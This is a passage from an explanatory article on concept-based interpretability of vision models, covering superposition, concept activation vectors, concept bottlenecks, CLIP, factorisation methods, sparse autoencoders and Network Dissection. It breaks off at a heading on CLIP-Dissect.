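# Concept-Based Interpretability of Vision Models and Text-Concept Vocabularies

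## Features, concepts and a shared space for images and words

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that uses human concepts to explain what a vision model represents. A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs information about it, such as the species of a bird or the severity of arthritis in a knee. To do this, it computes thousands of unlabelled intermediate numbers. A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name, such as a colour, part, texture, object or scene. Researchers try to connect the numbers to names like "striped" or "citrus fruit", so that people can check what a model has learned from its training images. The list of words or short phrases a method may use as names is its concept vocabulary.

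Saliency maps, an older kind of explanation, highlight the pixels that mattered most to a decision. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, objected that each map covers only one picture and that users cannot choose which concept it shows. If the ears are highlighted more brightly in one cat photograph than in another, a user still cannot tell from the two maps how much ears matter to the class "cat".

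### Neurons and directions

A vision network receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and passes them through a series of layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, using weights learned in training, and then applies a simple non-linear function, often one that sets negative values to zero. The m numbers that a layer outputs are the image's feature vector at that layer, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space.

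A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output. In convolutional networks, however, small filters slide across the image, and each filter produces a value at every position. Researchers usually count the whole map of values from one filter, called a channel, as a single neuron. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) averages the map over its positions to get one number per neuron for each image.

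Some neurons have an obvious meaning. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. In an early layer they found a family of curve detectors, each tuned to a different orientation. When they rotated an image that activated one detector, its activation gradually fell and the next detector in the family became active. Deeper in the network they found a neuron that detects dog heads at any angle. But another neuron, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share a subtle visual property, they generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, so no single word can name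 it correctly.

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, or equivalently a vector in feature space. The inner product of an image's feature vector with a direction measures how far the image lies along that direction. It is computed by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. A single neuron is the special case with a weight of one on its own coordinate and zero on the others. A layer can therefore represent a concept cleanly along some direction even when no single neuron does.

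### More concepts than neurons

The leading explanation for why training produces polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, while the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In this account, each concept i has a direction W_i, and the feature vector of an image is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x_i is the strength of concept i in that image.

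They tested the idea on very small networks that had to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. When most inputs contained most of the features, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an input with only one feature present also produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. A non-linear step can filter out small false readings, and rare features seldom occur together, so the errors seldom add up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions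 with less interference.

All this comes from toy networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how much generalises to real ones.

Superposition presupposes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts lie along directions. The main argument for it is that a layer begins by taking weighted sums, so the next layer can read a concept stored along a direction in one step, whereas a concept stored in a curved arrangement would take several. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is linear, is false. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, and at least one from vision, the handwritten digits in DINOv2. The weak form claims only that some features are linear, and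 hardly any finding could refute it. Lee, Canby and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. Much of the literature simply assumes linearity. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), for instance, assumes that one linear projection can read out any type of attribute, such as colour or material.

In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 image encoders to see whether the same change in a concept shifts an image's features in a consistent direction. For the change from "two" to "three", they paired each handwritten 2 with a closely matching handwritten 3, subtracted one feature vector from the other, and measured whether the differences pointed the same way. They did the same with raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within a single kind of image, the differences agreed better than chance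 in every model. But a direction found in one kind carried over to another in only 47 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 82 per cent for "ancient" to "modern" and 18 per cent for "dry" to "wet". Models trained on captioned images did better than classifiers trained on class labels, which often had a separate direction for each kind of picture. So a direction named from one kind of image may fail on another, as when a direction that tracks "dirty" in photographs of carpets does not work for swimming pools.

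### Concepts from labelled examples

The standard way to find the direction of a chosen concept is to compute a concept activation vector, a method from Kim and colleagues. For the concept "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things (about 30 from a search engine were enough in some of their experiments) and a second set of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the feature vectors at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier learns a flat boundary between them in feature space. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points to the striped side.

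Once they have the vector, Kim and colleagues test whether it matters to a decision by shifting the features of a zebra photograph very slightly along the "striped" direction and recording whether the network's score for "zebra" goes up. The sensitivity of the score to this shift is ∇h(f(x))·v, where f(x) is the feature vector, h the function that turns it into the zebra score and v the concept activation vector. The concept's overall score for the class is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. This test is needed because a linear classifier can often find a concept in features that the network never uses for its task. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) gives the same reason for intervening on the features rather than relying on linear classifiers alone.

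Even a random set of images produces a vector, so a vector may be meaningless. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. A vector can also capture associations the analyst didn't intend. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

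*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds concepts into a network from the start, whereas a concept activation vector describes a network that already exists. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier of the form f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into scores for k named concepts and f predicts the class from those scores alone. For a bird photograph, g scores wing colour, beak shape and so on, and f uses the scores to pick one of 200 species. A user can correct a wrong concept score and see how the prediction changes. On knee x-rays graded for severity from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, the best bottleneck model misidentified about 20 per cent of photographs, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also used linear classifiers to read the same bird attributes from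 the ordinary network, and got about 9 per cent of them wrong, compared with 3 per cent in the bottleneck models. An ordinary network evidently does not represent every human concept as a direction that is easy to read.

Both techniques depend on human labour. Concept activation vectors need a new collection of images for every concept, which is manageable for ten concepts but impractical for ten thousand. Bottleneck models, in this original form, need a label for every concept on every training image. The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs and 112 attributes, or 1.3 million labels, and these were noisy enough that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. Radiologists had to assess the ten concepts on the 36,369 knee x-rays. Some concepts also take more expertise to label than others. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a chest x-ray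 collection in which a layperson can spot a fracture, but an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and some attributes take a radiologist. Bottleneck models can partly offset this work by needing fewer training images. On the knee x-rays, one matched the ordinary network with a quarter of the training data.

Even with enough money for labelling, labels cover only the concepts that somebody thought of in advance. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, warn that several chosen concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the most important one remains undiscovered.

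### CLIP and the word as a classifier

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has two networks. The image encoder E_I turns an image into a vector, and the text encoder E_T turns text into a vector of the same length.

CLIP trains on batches of N images and their N captions. It computes the similarity of all N × N pairings, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. With 32,768 pairs in a batch, the encoders have to match each image to its caption among 32,768 candidates, and each caption to its image among as many. Training produces a shared space in which an image and a text that describes it receive similar vectors. Since CLIP scales every vector to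 length one, the inner product E_I(x)·E_T(t) is the cosine of the angle between the image and text vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

This made-up example illustrates the arithmetic with three dimensions, though real CLIP vectors have hundreds. A photograph of a zebra has the image vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), which we compare with the vectors of three words.

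| Word | Text vector | Inner product with the image | Share after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| striped | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 | 90% |
| spotted | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.36 + 0.38 + 0 = 0.74 | 10% |
| citrus fruit | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0 + 0.22 + 0 = 0.22 | under 1% |

The last column comes from the softmax function, which turns scores into shares that add up to one. It multiplies each score by a constant (10 here), takes the exponential, and divides by the total of the exponentials. Removing "striped" from the list leaves the inner product for "spotted" at 0.74 but raises its share to over 99 per cent. Some word always gets the largest share, and with a poor list that share can be very high even if the word is a poor match.

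The text vector plays the same role as the concept activation vector. In both methods, each concept has one vector, and the inner product of that vector with an image's features is the concept score. Kim and colleagues had to learn the vector for "striped" from photographs of striped things, whereas CLIP computes it from the word. Radford and colleagues describe CLIP's text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier from text. They found that CLIP, given only the names of the classes, did as well on average as a linear classifier trained on the same features with four labelled images per class. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, the trained classifier needed 16 images per class to match CLIP.

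With a shared space for images and words, a list of words can replace a labelled image collection, and adding a concept requires only one more line of text. Oikarinen and Weng use the 20,000 most common English words as their default vocabulary, which is far too many to label images for by hand.

Radford and colleagues estimate that a class name is as useful as anywhere from less than one to 184 labelled examples per class, depending on the dataset. CLIP did badly at counting objects, classifying satellite images and detecting tumours in lymph nodes. A single word can also be ambiguous. ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and "boxer" may mean a dog or an athlete. Putting the word into a sentence such as "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet" gives the encoder some context. These experiments mostly tested the names of whole classes, so they are better evidence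 for object words than for words for textures or colours.

The vector for "striped" lies in CLIP's space, but the network under study has its own feature space, so one cannot simply take an inner product between the two. Both models can, however, process the same images. CLIP scores each image for each word, the other network produces its activations, and a method can then look for neurons whose activations rise and fall with a word's scores. CLIP-Dissect names neurons this way.

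### Words first or concepts first

*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by the order of their steps. Some methods start with a chosen list of words and then look for those concepts in the model. Concept activation vectors, concept bottleneck models and Label-free CBM (2023), which trains a bottleneck classifier without human concept labels, all work this way. Every concept has a name from the start, but these methods can't detect a concept missing from the list, however heavily the model relies on it.

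Another approach is to discover concepts in the model first and name them afterwards. An algorithm searches the feature vectors for recurring structure without using any words. It may do this by clustering, by factoring a matrix of activations or, more recently, with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a large set of directions. This can turn up concepts that nobody thought to list, but also directions that correspond to nothing a person would recognise. In 2024 the survey still listed manual labelling as a necessary last step, in which someone looks at what the algorithm found and names it.

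## Finding concepts without labels

At first, methods that discover concepts before naming them clustered several thousand pieces of photographs. Within a few years, they were learning large sets of directions from hundreds of millions of feature vectors.

### Clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which explains an image classifier one class at a time. For "police van", ACE starts with 50 photographs of police vans. It divides each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, which gives 7,250 segments for the class. It uses three sizes because large segments tend to contain whole objects and small ones tend to contain textures. ACE then resizes each segment to the network's input size, fills any space around it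 with grey, and records the feature vector the network produces for it at one late layer.

ACE then groups the vectors with k-means, which places 25 centres in feature space, assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and discards clusters that come from only one or a few photographs. Each remaining cluster counts as a concept. ACE uses its segments as the examples for a concept activation vector and ranks the concepts by the score that Kim and colleagues devised for such vectors.

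For police vans, the important clusters included tyres and the police logo, while asphalt did not matter. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then checked 50 training photographs of that class and found a jersey in 48. An analyst choosing concepts in advance might never have tested jerseys, which is the main argument for discovery.

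The clusters also made sense to people. Thirty participants picked the odd one out of six image segments 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent of the time for hand-labelled ones. Ghorbani and colleagues then scattered segments from a class's four top concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network still chose the right class more than 80 per cent of the time, even without the parts in their normal arrangement.

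ACE's weak point is its segmentation. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) objects that the segmentation algorithm uses only pixels, so ACE explains regions of an image rather than concepts inside the network. A tyre on a grey background is also unlike anything in the training photographs, so the network may process it unusually. K-means causes problems too. It puts each segment in exactly one cluster, even if the segment is both striped and furry, and it can return near-duplicate clusters. For example, ACE found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, and Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents these differently.

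### Factorising activations

ICE (invertible concept-based explanation) replaces the segments with the network's own feature maps. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, start from the fact that a late convolutional layer computes a vector at every position of a coarse grid over the image. In ResNet50, a widely used classifier, the grid is 7 by 7 and each vector has 2,048 values. ICE stacks the vectors from all positions in all images of a class into one matrix A and looks for two smaller matrices with

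A ≈ UV.

Each row of V is a direction in feature space, which ICE treats as a concept. Each row of U gives the strength of each concept at one position. ICE uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in U or V. Concepts therefore can't cancel each other out, so the factorisation tends to split an image of a dog into parts such as eyes, muzzle and fur.

ACE's clusters cannot be converted back into the network's features, so nobody can measure how much they leave out. With ICE, an analyst can multiply U by V to rebuild the features, feed them into the remaining layers and count how often the prediction changes. Zhang and colleagues used this test to compare NMF with k-means and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions that capture the most variation. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means did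 worst. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from features rebuilt by NMF or PCA reduced accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent.

People found PCA's directions much harder to use. In one experiment, 157 participants each saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to find the matching concept among five candidates. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, they were right 74 per cent of the time with NMF, 66 per cent with clusters and 38 per cent with PCA. NMF's lead over clustering was statistically significant in only one of three set-ups, and each of the nine groups had only about 17 people. On both ImageNet networks, participants who saw PCA concepts did worse than the others but were about as confident, so people's confidence about what a concept means seems to be poor evidence that it means anything.

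*CRAFT* (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization; Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies the same factorisation to random crops of images. Modern classifiers often see crops during training, so a crop is a more natural input than a segment on a grey background. CRAFT averages the feature map over its positions to get one vector per crop. It selects images by the network's predicted class rather than their true label, so that the concepts also cover the network's mistakes. In one example, a network classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced the error to two concepts, one resembling dirt, which is common in shovel images, and the other resembling ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow.

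The last layers of a classifier tend to blend everything that belongs to a class, so a concept found there may be a mixture. CRAFT therefore works recursively. It takes the 10 per cent of crops that score highest for an unclear concept and factorises their activations at an earlier layer to find sub-concepts. In an odd-one-out test, 37 non-experts were right 61 per cent of the time with the original concepts and 67 per cent with the sub-concepts. Experts improved from 70 to 75 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

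To measure how much a concept matters to the prediction, CRAFT multiplies the concept scores by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the features and records how the class score Y varies. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where M₋ᵢ stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the average variance that remains after fixing those multipliers. The index therefore includes effects that concept i has only in combination with others, which a measurement along one direction at a time can miss.

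The concepts helped people predict a classifier's output, but only on some tasks. Fel and colleagues asked participants to guess how a biased classifier of huskies and wolves would label new images. In the final session, participants were right 63 per cent of the time without explanations, 73 per cent with ACE and 96 per cent with CRAFT. With a classifier of red and kit foxes, the CRAFT group scored 49 per cent, lower than the 59 per cent scored by the group without explanations.

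### One problem with different constraints

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that clustering and factorisation solve the same problem. Each method searches for U and V that minimise the squared error ‖A − UV‖², with different constraints on U and V. This is dictionary learning, a long-established problem in signal processing. The rows of V form the dictionary, and each row of U is the code that rebuilds one feature vector from it. The table gives the paper's measurements for ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes.

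| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Share of scores equal to zero | Difference between dictionaries from different images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (as in ACE) | Each vector uses exactly one concept | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| PCA | Directions are at right angles | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

PCA has the lowest reconstruction error, but it uses every concept for every image, and its directions change the most when the images change. Because it finds directions of variation, it can also miss a concept that is equally present throughout a class, such as the head in photographs of dogs. K-means is stable and simple but can't represent a combination of concepts. Fel and colleagues preferred NMF as a compromise between the two.

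A good reconstruction doesn't show that the network uses a concept. Grass may help to rebuild the features of a St Bernard photograph without affecting the prediction "St Bernard", so ACE, ICE and CRAFT all score importance separately. Importance is easy to calculate in the layer before the output, where the class score is a weighted sum of the features. If w holds the weights for the class, concept i contributes exactly uᵢ(Vᵢ·w) to the score of the rebuilt features. In earlier layers, the contribution has no such simple formula.

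*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the argument to concept bottleneck models. Their concept scores are also non-negative weights on a set of directions, but those directions come from human labels rather than reconstruction.

### Sparse autoencoders

Replacing the constraint on U once more gives the sparse autoencoder (SAE). A small neural network computes the code, and only a few entries of the code may differ from zero. For a feature vector x with d coordinates, the encoder computes

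z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

and the decoder rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_pre, takes one weighted sum per latent, adds a bias, and applies the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. The entries of z are the activations of the latents. Each column of W_dec is the dictionary direction that belongs to one latent, so x̂ is the offset plus a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise

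‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation and so pushes most latents to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The network under study stays unchanged throughout.

The dictionary usually has more directions than the feature space has coordinates, to make room for concepts in superposition. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) normally uses five times as many, which gives 3,840 directions for the 768 coordinates of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels or captions. With these extra directions, the same vector can be rebuilt in infinitely many ways, so the sparsity penalty is needed to select one that uses little activation.

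An SAE can train on one vector per image or one per patch. Vision transformers such as DINOv2 divide an image into a grid of patches and compute a vector for each patch, plus a summary vector for the whole image. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that most vision SAEs use the whole-image vectors. Patch vectors show where a concept occurs, and an analyst can still get an image-level score by taking each latent's highest activation over the patches. They also supply far more training data. With DINOv2's 14 by 14 grid, the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs yield about 250 million patch vectors.

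SAEs can handle this quantity because they learn from small batches by gradient descent, and the trained encoder produces the code for a new image in a single pass. CRAFT has to solve a small optimisation problem for each new image. Fel and colleagues compared the methods on DINOv2 with codes that were 90 per cent zeros. An SAE accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the features, while two variants of NMF accounted for 67 and 55 per cent. One of their DINOv2 dictionaries had 16,000 concepts, including one for the shadows of dogs, one for the edges of petals, and one for barbers that excluded their customers.

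### Three concepts in two neurons

A sparse code can separate concepts that share neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "striped" along (1, 0), "furry" along (0, 1) and "citrus fruit" along (0.6, 0.8). Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first responds to stripes and citrus fruit and the second to fur and citrus fruit.

Assume an SAE has learned these three directions, has no biases, and keeps only the latent with the largest inner product.

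| Image | Neurons | Striped | Furry | Citrus fruit | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped shirt | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | striped 1 |
| Fur rug | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | furry 1 |
| Orange | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | citrus fruit 1 |
| Faint orange | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | citrus fruit 0.5 |

In every row, multiplying the code by its direction gives the exact neuron values, and one latent identifies the concept. The orange also has another perfect reconstruction, 0.6 times "striped" plus 0.8 times "furry". A method that minimised only reconstruction error could produce either. The L1 penalty is 1.4 for the combination and 1 for "citrus fruit" alone, so it favours the right answer. NMF could rebuild all four images from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so adding a third wouldn't improve its reconstruction. PCA couldn't add a third, because its directions must be at right angles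 to each other and a plane has room for only two.

A tiger with stripes of strength 0.6 and fur of strength 0.8 has neuron values (0.6, 0.8), so the SAE identifies it as an orange. No method could tell the two images apart from this layer alone, because their neuron values are identical. The separation works only as long as stripes and fur seldom occur together, which is also the condition that makes superposition useful to a network. A real layer has hundreds of neurons and much more room to keep such combinations apart.

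A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents, K, for each image. The example used K = 1, but in practice K is larger. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains the trade-off between TopK and an L1 penalty. The L1 penalty shrinks every activation, so the SAE underestimates even concepts that are plainly present. TopK avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty, but it allows the same number of concepts for an empty sky as for a crowded street. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some images can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

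### Splitting, absorption and merging

A short code with a small error may not match the concepts a person would choose. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of mismatch.

Feature splitting spreads one concept over several latents. "Striped belly" on a bird may split into a latent for the stripes and another for the belly, neither of which picks out striped bellies by itself. Larger dictionaries make splitting easier, because specialised directions can lower the reconstruction error without lengthening the code. Klotz and colleagues found that moderate sizes gave the most interpretable SAEs. But not every split is a mistake, because if a network treats calm and wavy water differently, two latents describe it better than one. It is similarly unclear whether ACE's three ocean concepts should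 count as one.

In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept stops responding to some specific cases of it. For example, an SAE might have separate latents for "dog" and "poodle", with directions at right angles. A poodle should activate both at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. But if the "poodle" direction shifts to halfway between the two, that latent alone can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, about 1.41. Training favours this solution because its penalty is smaller. The "dog" latent then responds to every dog except poodles, so the label "dog" is too broad for it.

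The Matryoshka SAE changes the loss to discourage this. It puts the latents in order, rebuilds the vector from the first few alone, from a longer run of them, and from the full set, and adds up the losses. If "dog" comes early in the order and "poodle" late, the short run doesn't include "poodle", so "dog" must respond to poodles too. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared this design with an ordinary SAE on synthetic data with general features and special cases of them. In the ordinary SAE, the general latents stayed at zero whenever the latents for their special cases were active. The features in that test were known by construction, which they never are in a real vision model.

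Merging happens when two concepts nearly always appear together. As in the poodle example, a single latent for "tyre on asphalt" incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for tyre and asphalt. No penalty on code length can separate the two concepts, because only images that show one without the other can lead the SAE to learn a latent for each.

In the archetypal paper, Fel and colleagues tested separation directly using collages of four objects, such as different gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. They trained SAEs with as many latents as there were objects and checked how well the best latent for each object indicated its presence. On DINOv2, a TopK SAE averaged 81 per cent accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds because, if all objects appear equally often, always answering "absent" would be right 56 per cent of the time for a set of 9 and 80 per cent for a set of 20.

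### Dictionaries that change between runs

Two SAEs with the same design and training data can learn different dictionaries. Fel and colleagues trained each kind four times, changing only the random starting point. They then matched directions one to one between runs, as closely as possible, and averaged the cosine similarity of the matched pairs, where 1 means identical dictionaries. On DINOv2, TopK SAEs scored 0.54 and ordinary ones 0.71, compared with about 0.93 for the two relatives of NMF. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no good counterpart in another, where the closest direction had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

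They interpret a score near 0.5 as meaning that, to a first approximation, half the concepts survived and the other half are new. The average can't establish that, because it would also be near 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees. Either way, a concept that an analyst finds in a model may be an accident of the training run, so the analyst should at least check whether it turns up again.

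The archetypal SAE makes every direction a weighted average of real feature vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to one. An ordinary SAE has no such limit, so its directions may point to places where the network never produces features. The 250 million vectors are too many to average over, so the archetypal SAE first reduces them to 32,000 k-means centres. A relaxed version, which allows small departures from these averages, scored 0.93 for stability on DINOv2 and accounted for 89 per cent of the variation, about as much as TopK.

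Some of that gain may arise because the directions in the archetypal dictionaries are much more alike than those in TopK dictionaries. On one measure of how many independent dimensions a dictionary spans, the archetypal dictionaries scored 6 and the TopK dictionaries 142. Fel and colleagues count this similarity as useful structure, but two dictionaries full of similar directions will also match well almost regardless of what they represent. The collage test is better evidence because a dictionary has to tell objects apart to score well, and the relaxed archetypal SAE reached 94 per cent on DINOv2.

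Comparing different models raises a similar problem, because latent 200 in one dictionary may be unrelated to latent 200 in another if the two were trained separately. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one set of latents for several models at once. Each model has its own decoder, and the shared code has to reconstruct the features of all of them. Each latent then corresponds to the same pattern of activity in every model, although the method is less suited to concepts that only one model represents.

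### Directions without names

An ACE concept is a group of image segments, and an SAE latent is a direction together with the images that activate it most. A person still has to name each one. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a fitting name may not exist, even when the dictionary is large, its directions are nearly perpendicular and its codes are sparse.

People only partly agree on what to call a concept. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe each ACE concept in one word, 56 per cent on average gave the most common word or a synonym. Participants in the ICE experiment also wrote short descriptions. On the two ImageNet networks, their descriptions of NMF concepts were not significantly more alike than those of PCA concepts, although people recognised the NMF concepts far more reliably on at least one of the networks. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues acknowledge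 that some concepts are hard to label and that the choice of label can reflect what the viewer expected to find. They suggest that image-captioning models could help.

The number of directions is also a problem. At one minute each, naming the 16,000 directions in that DINOv2 dictionary would take 267 hours, and retraining the dictionary could mean redoing much of that work.

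## Matching words to neurons by what activates them

Researchers automated the naming of single neurons years before they had dictionaries of thousands of directions to name. In the basic procedure, they pass a large set of images through the network, record how strongly each image activates the neuron, and look for a word that fits the high-activation images better than the other images. The main difficulty is determining which words fit which images.

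### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used images in which people had already marked the concepts. They merged five existing collections into one called Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset). Broden labels the exact pixels for most concepts, while scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a total of 1,197 concepts, which include scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

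The method measures how well a neuron's activation map outlines each concept. For neuron k, it finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across all the images. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, M_k. If L_c is the region labelled with concept c, the score is the intersection over union,

IoU = |M_k ∩ L_c| / |M_k ∪ L_c|,

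with the areas added up over the whole dataset. If a neuron's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 3,000 and they share 300, the score is 300/3,700, or about 0.08. The neuron gets the word with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The threshold makes high scores impossible for common concepts, so this cut-off is less lenient than it looks. A colour that fills an eighth of all pixels can score at most about 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, even if the neuron responds to nothing else. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many neurons get a label but not how networks rank.

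They also tested whether single neurons are worth naming. They randomly rotated the feature space of one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that each new coordinate mixed all 256 neurons. The rotated layer contained the same information but matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. In that network, neurons line up with nameable concepts far more often than random directions do. Directions selected by an algorithm might still match concepts better than neurons do.

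The labels were best in late layers. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Bau and colleagues attribute the gap in early layers to Broden's limited vocabulary for colours and textures.

The fixed vocabulary was the method's main limitation. If a neuron detects something missing from Broden, it gets a wrong label or none, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. Networks trained on ImageNet learn to distinguish many animal species, and methods based on Broden describe these networks poorly. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) suspect that this is because Broden lacks species names. To add a species, someone would have to outline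 it in new photographs. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even in the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of neurons scored above 0.04, and that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts matched any neuron. It also argues that overlap with a concept doesn't show what the neuron contributes to the network's prediction.

### Formulas and captions

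*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) joins the same labels with AND, OR and NOT, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars can be labelled "cat OR car". The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) gives the example "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". These formulas reach a higher IoU than single words, but there are too many to check them all. According to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), a full search in the original setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. The 2020 method therefore uses beam search, which keeps a few of the best formulas at each length and extends only those, so it may miss the best one. It also still needs an outline for every basic concept.

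*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) replaced the word list with captions, in a method called MILAN. People looked at the 15 images that most activated a neuron, with the active regions highlighted, and described what those regions had in common. Three people did this for each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks. MILAN trains two models on the resulting 60,000 captions. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the set of highlighted images E with the phrase d. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use d for any neuron. For a new neuron, MILAN looks for the phrase with the highest value of

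log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

The second term counts against vague phrases that would suit almost any neuron, and λ controls how much.

MILAN can produce descriptions such as "splashes of water", which had no clear equivalent in the earlier word lists. On four networks not used in its training, its descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 for similarity to human captions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for a version of Network Dissection. The test favored MILAN because it was trained on captions collected in the same way. It also made mistakes on images unlike those in its training data, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. Extending it to new kinds of images requires collecting more captions.

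### CLIP-Dissect

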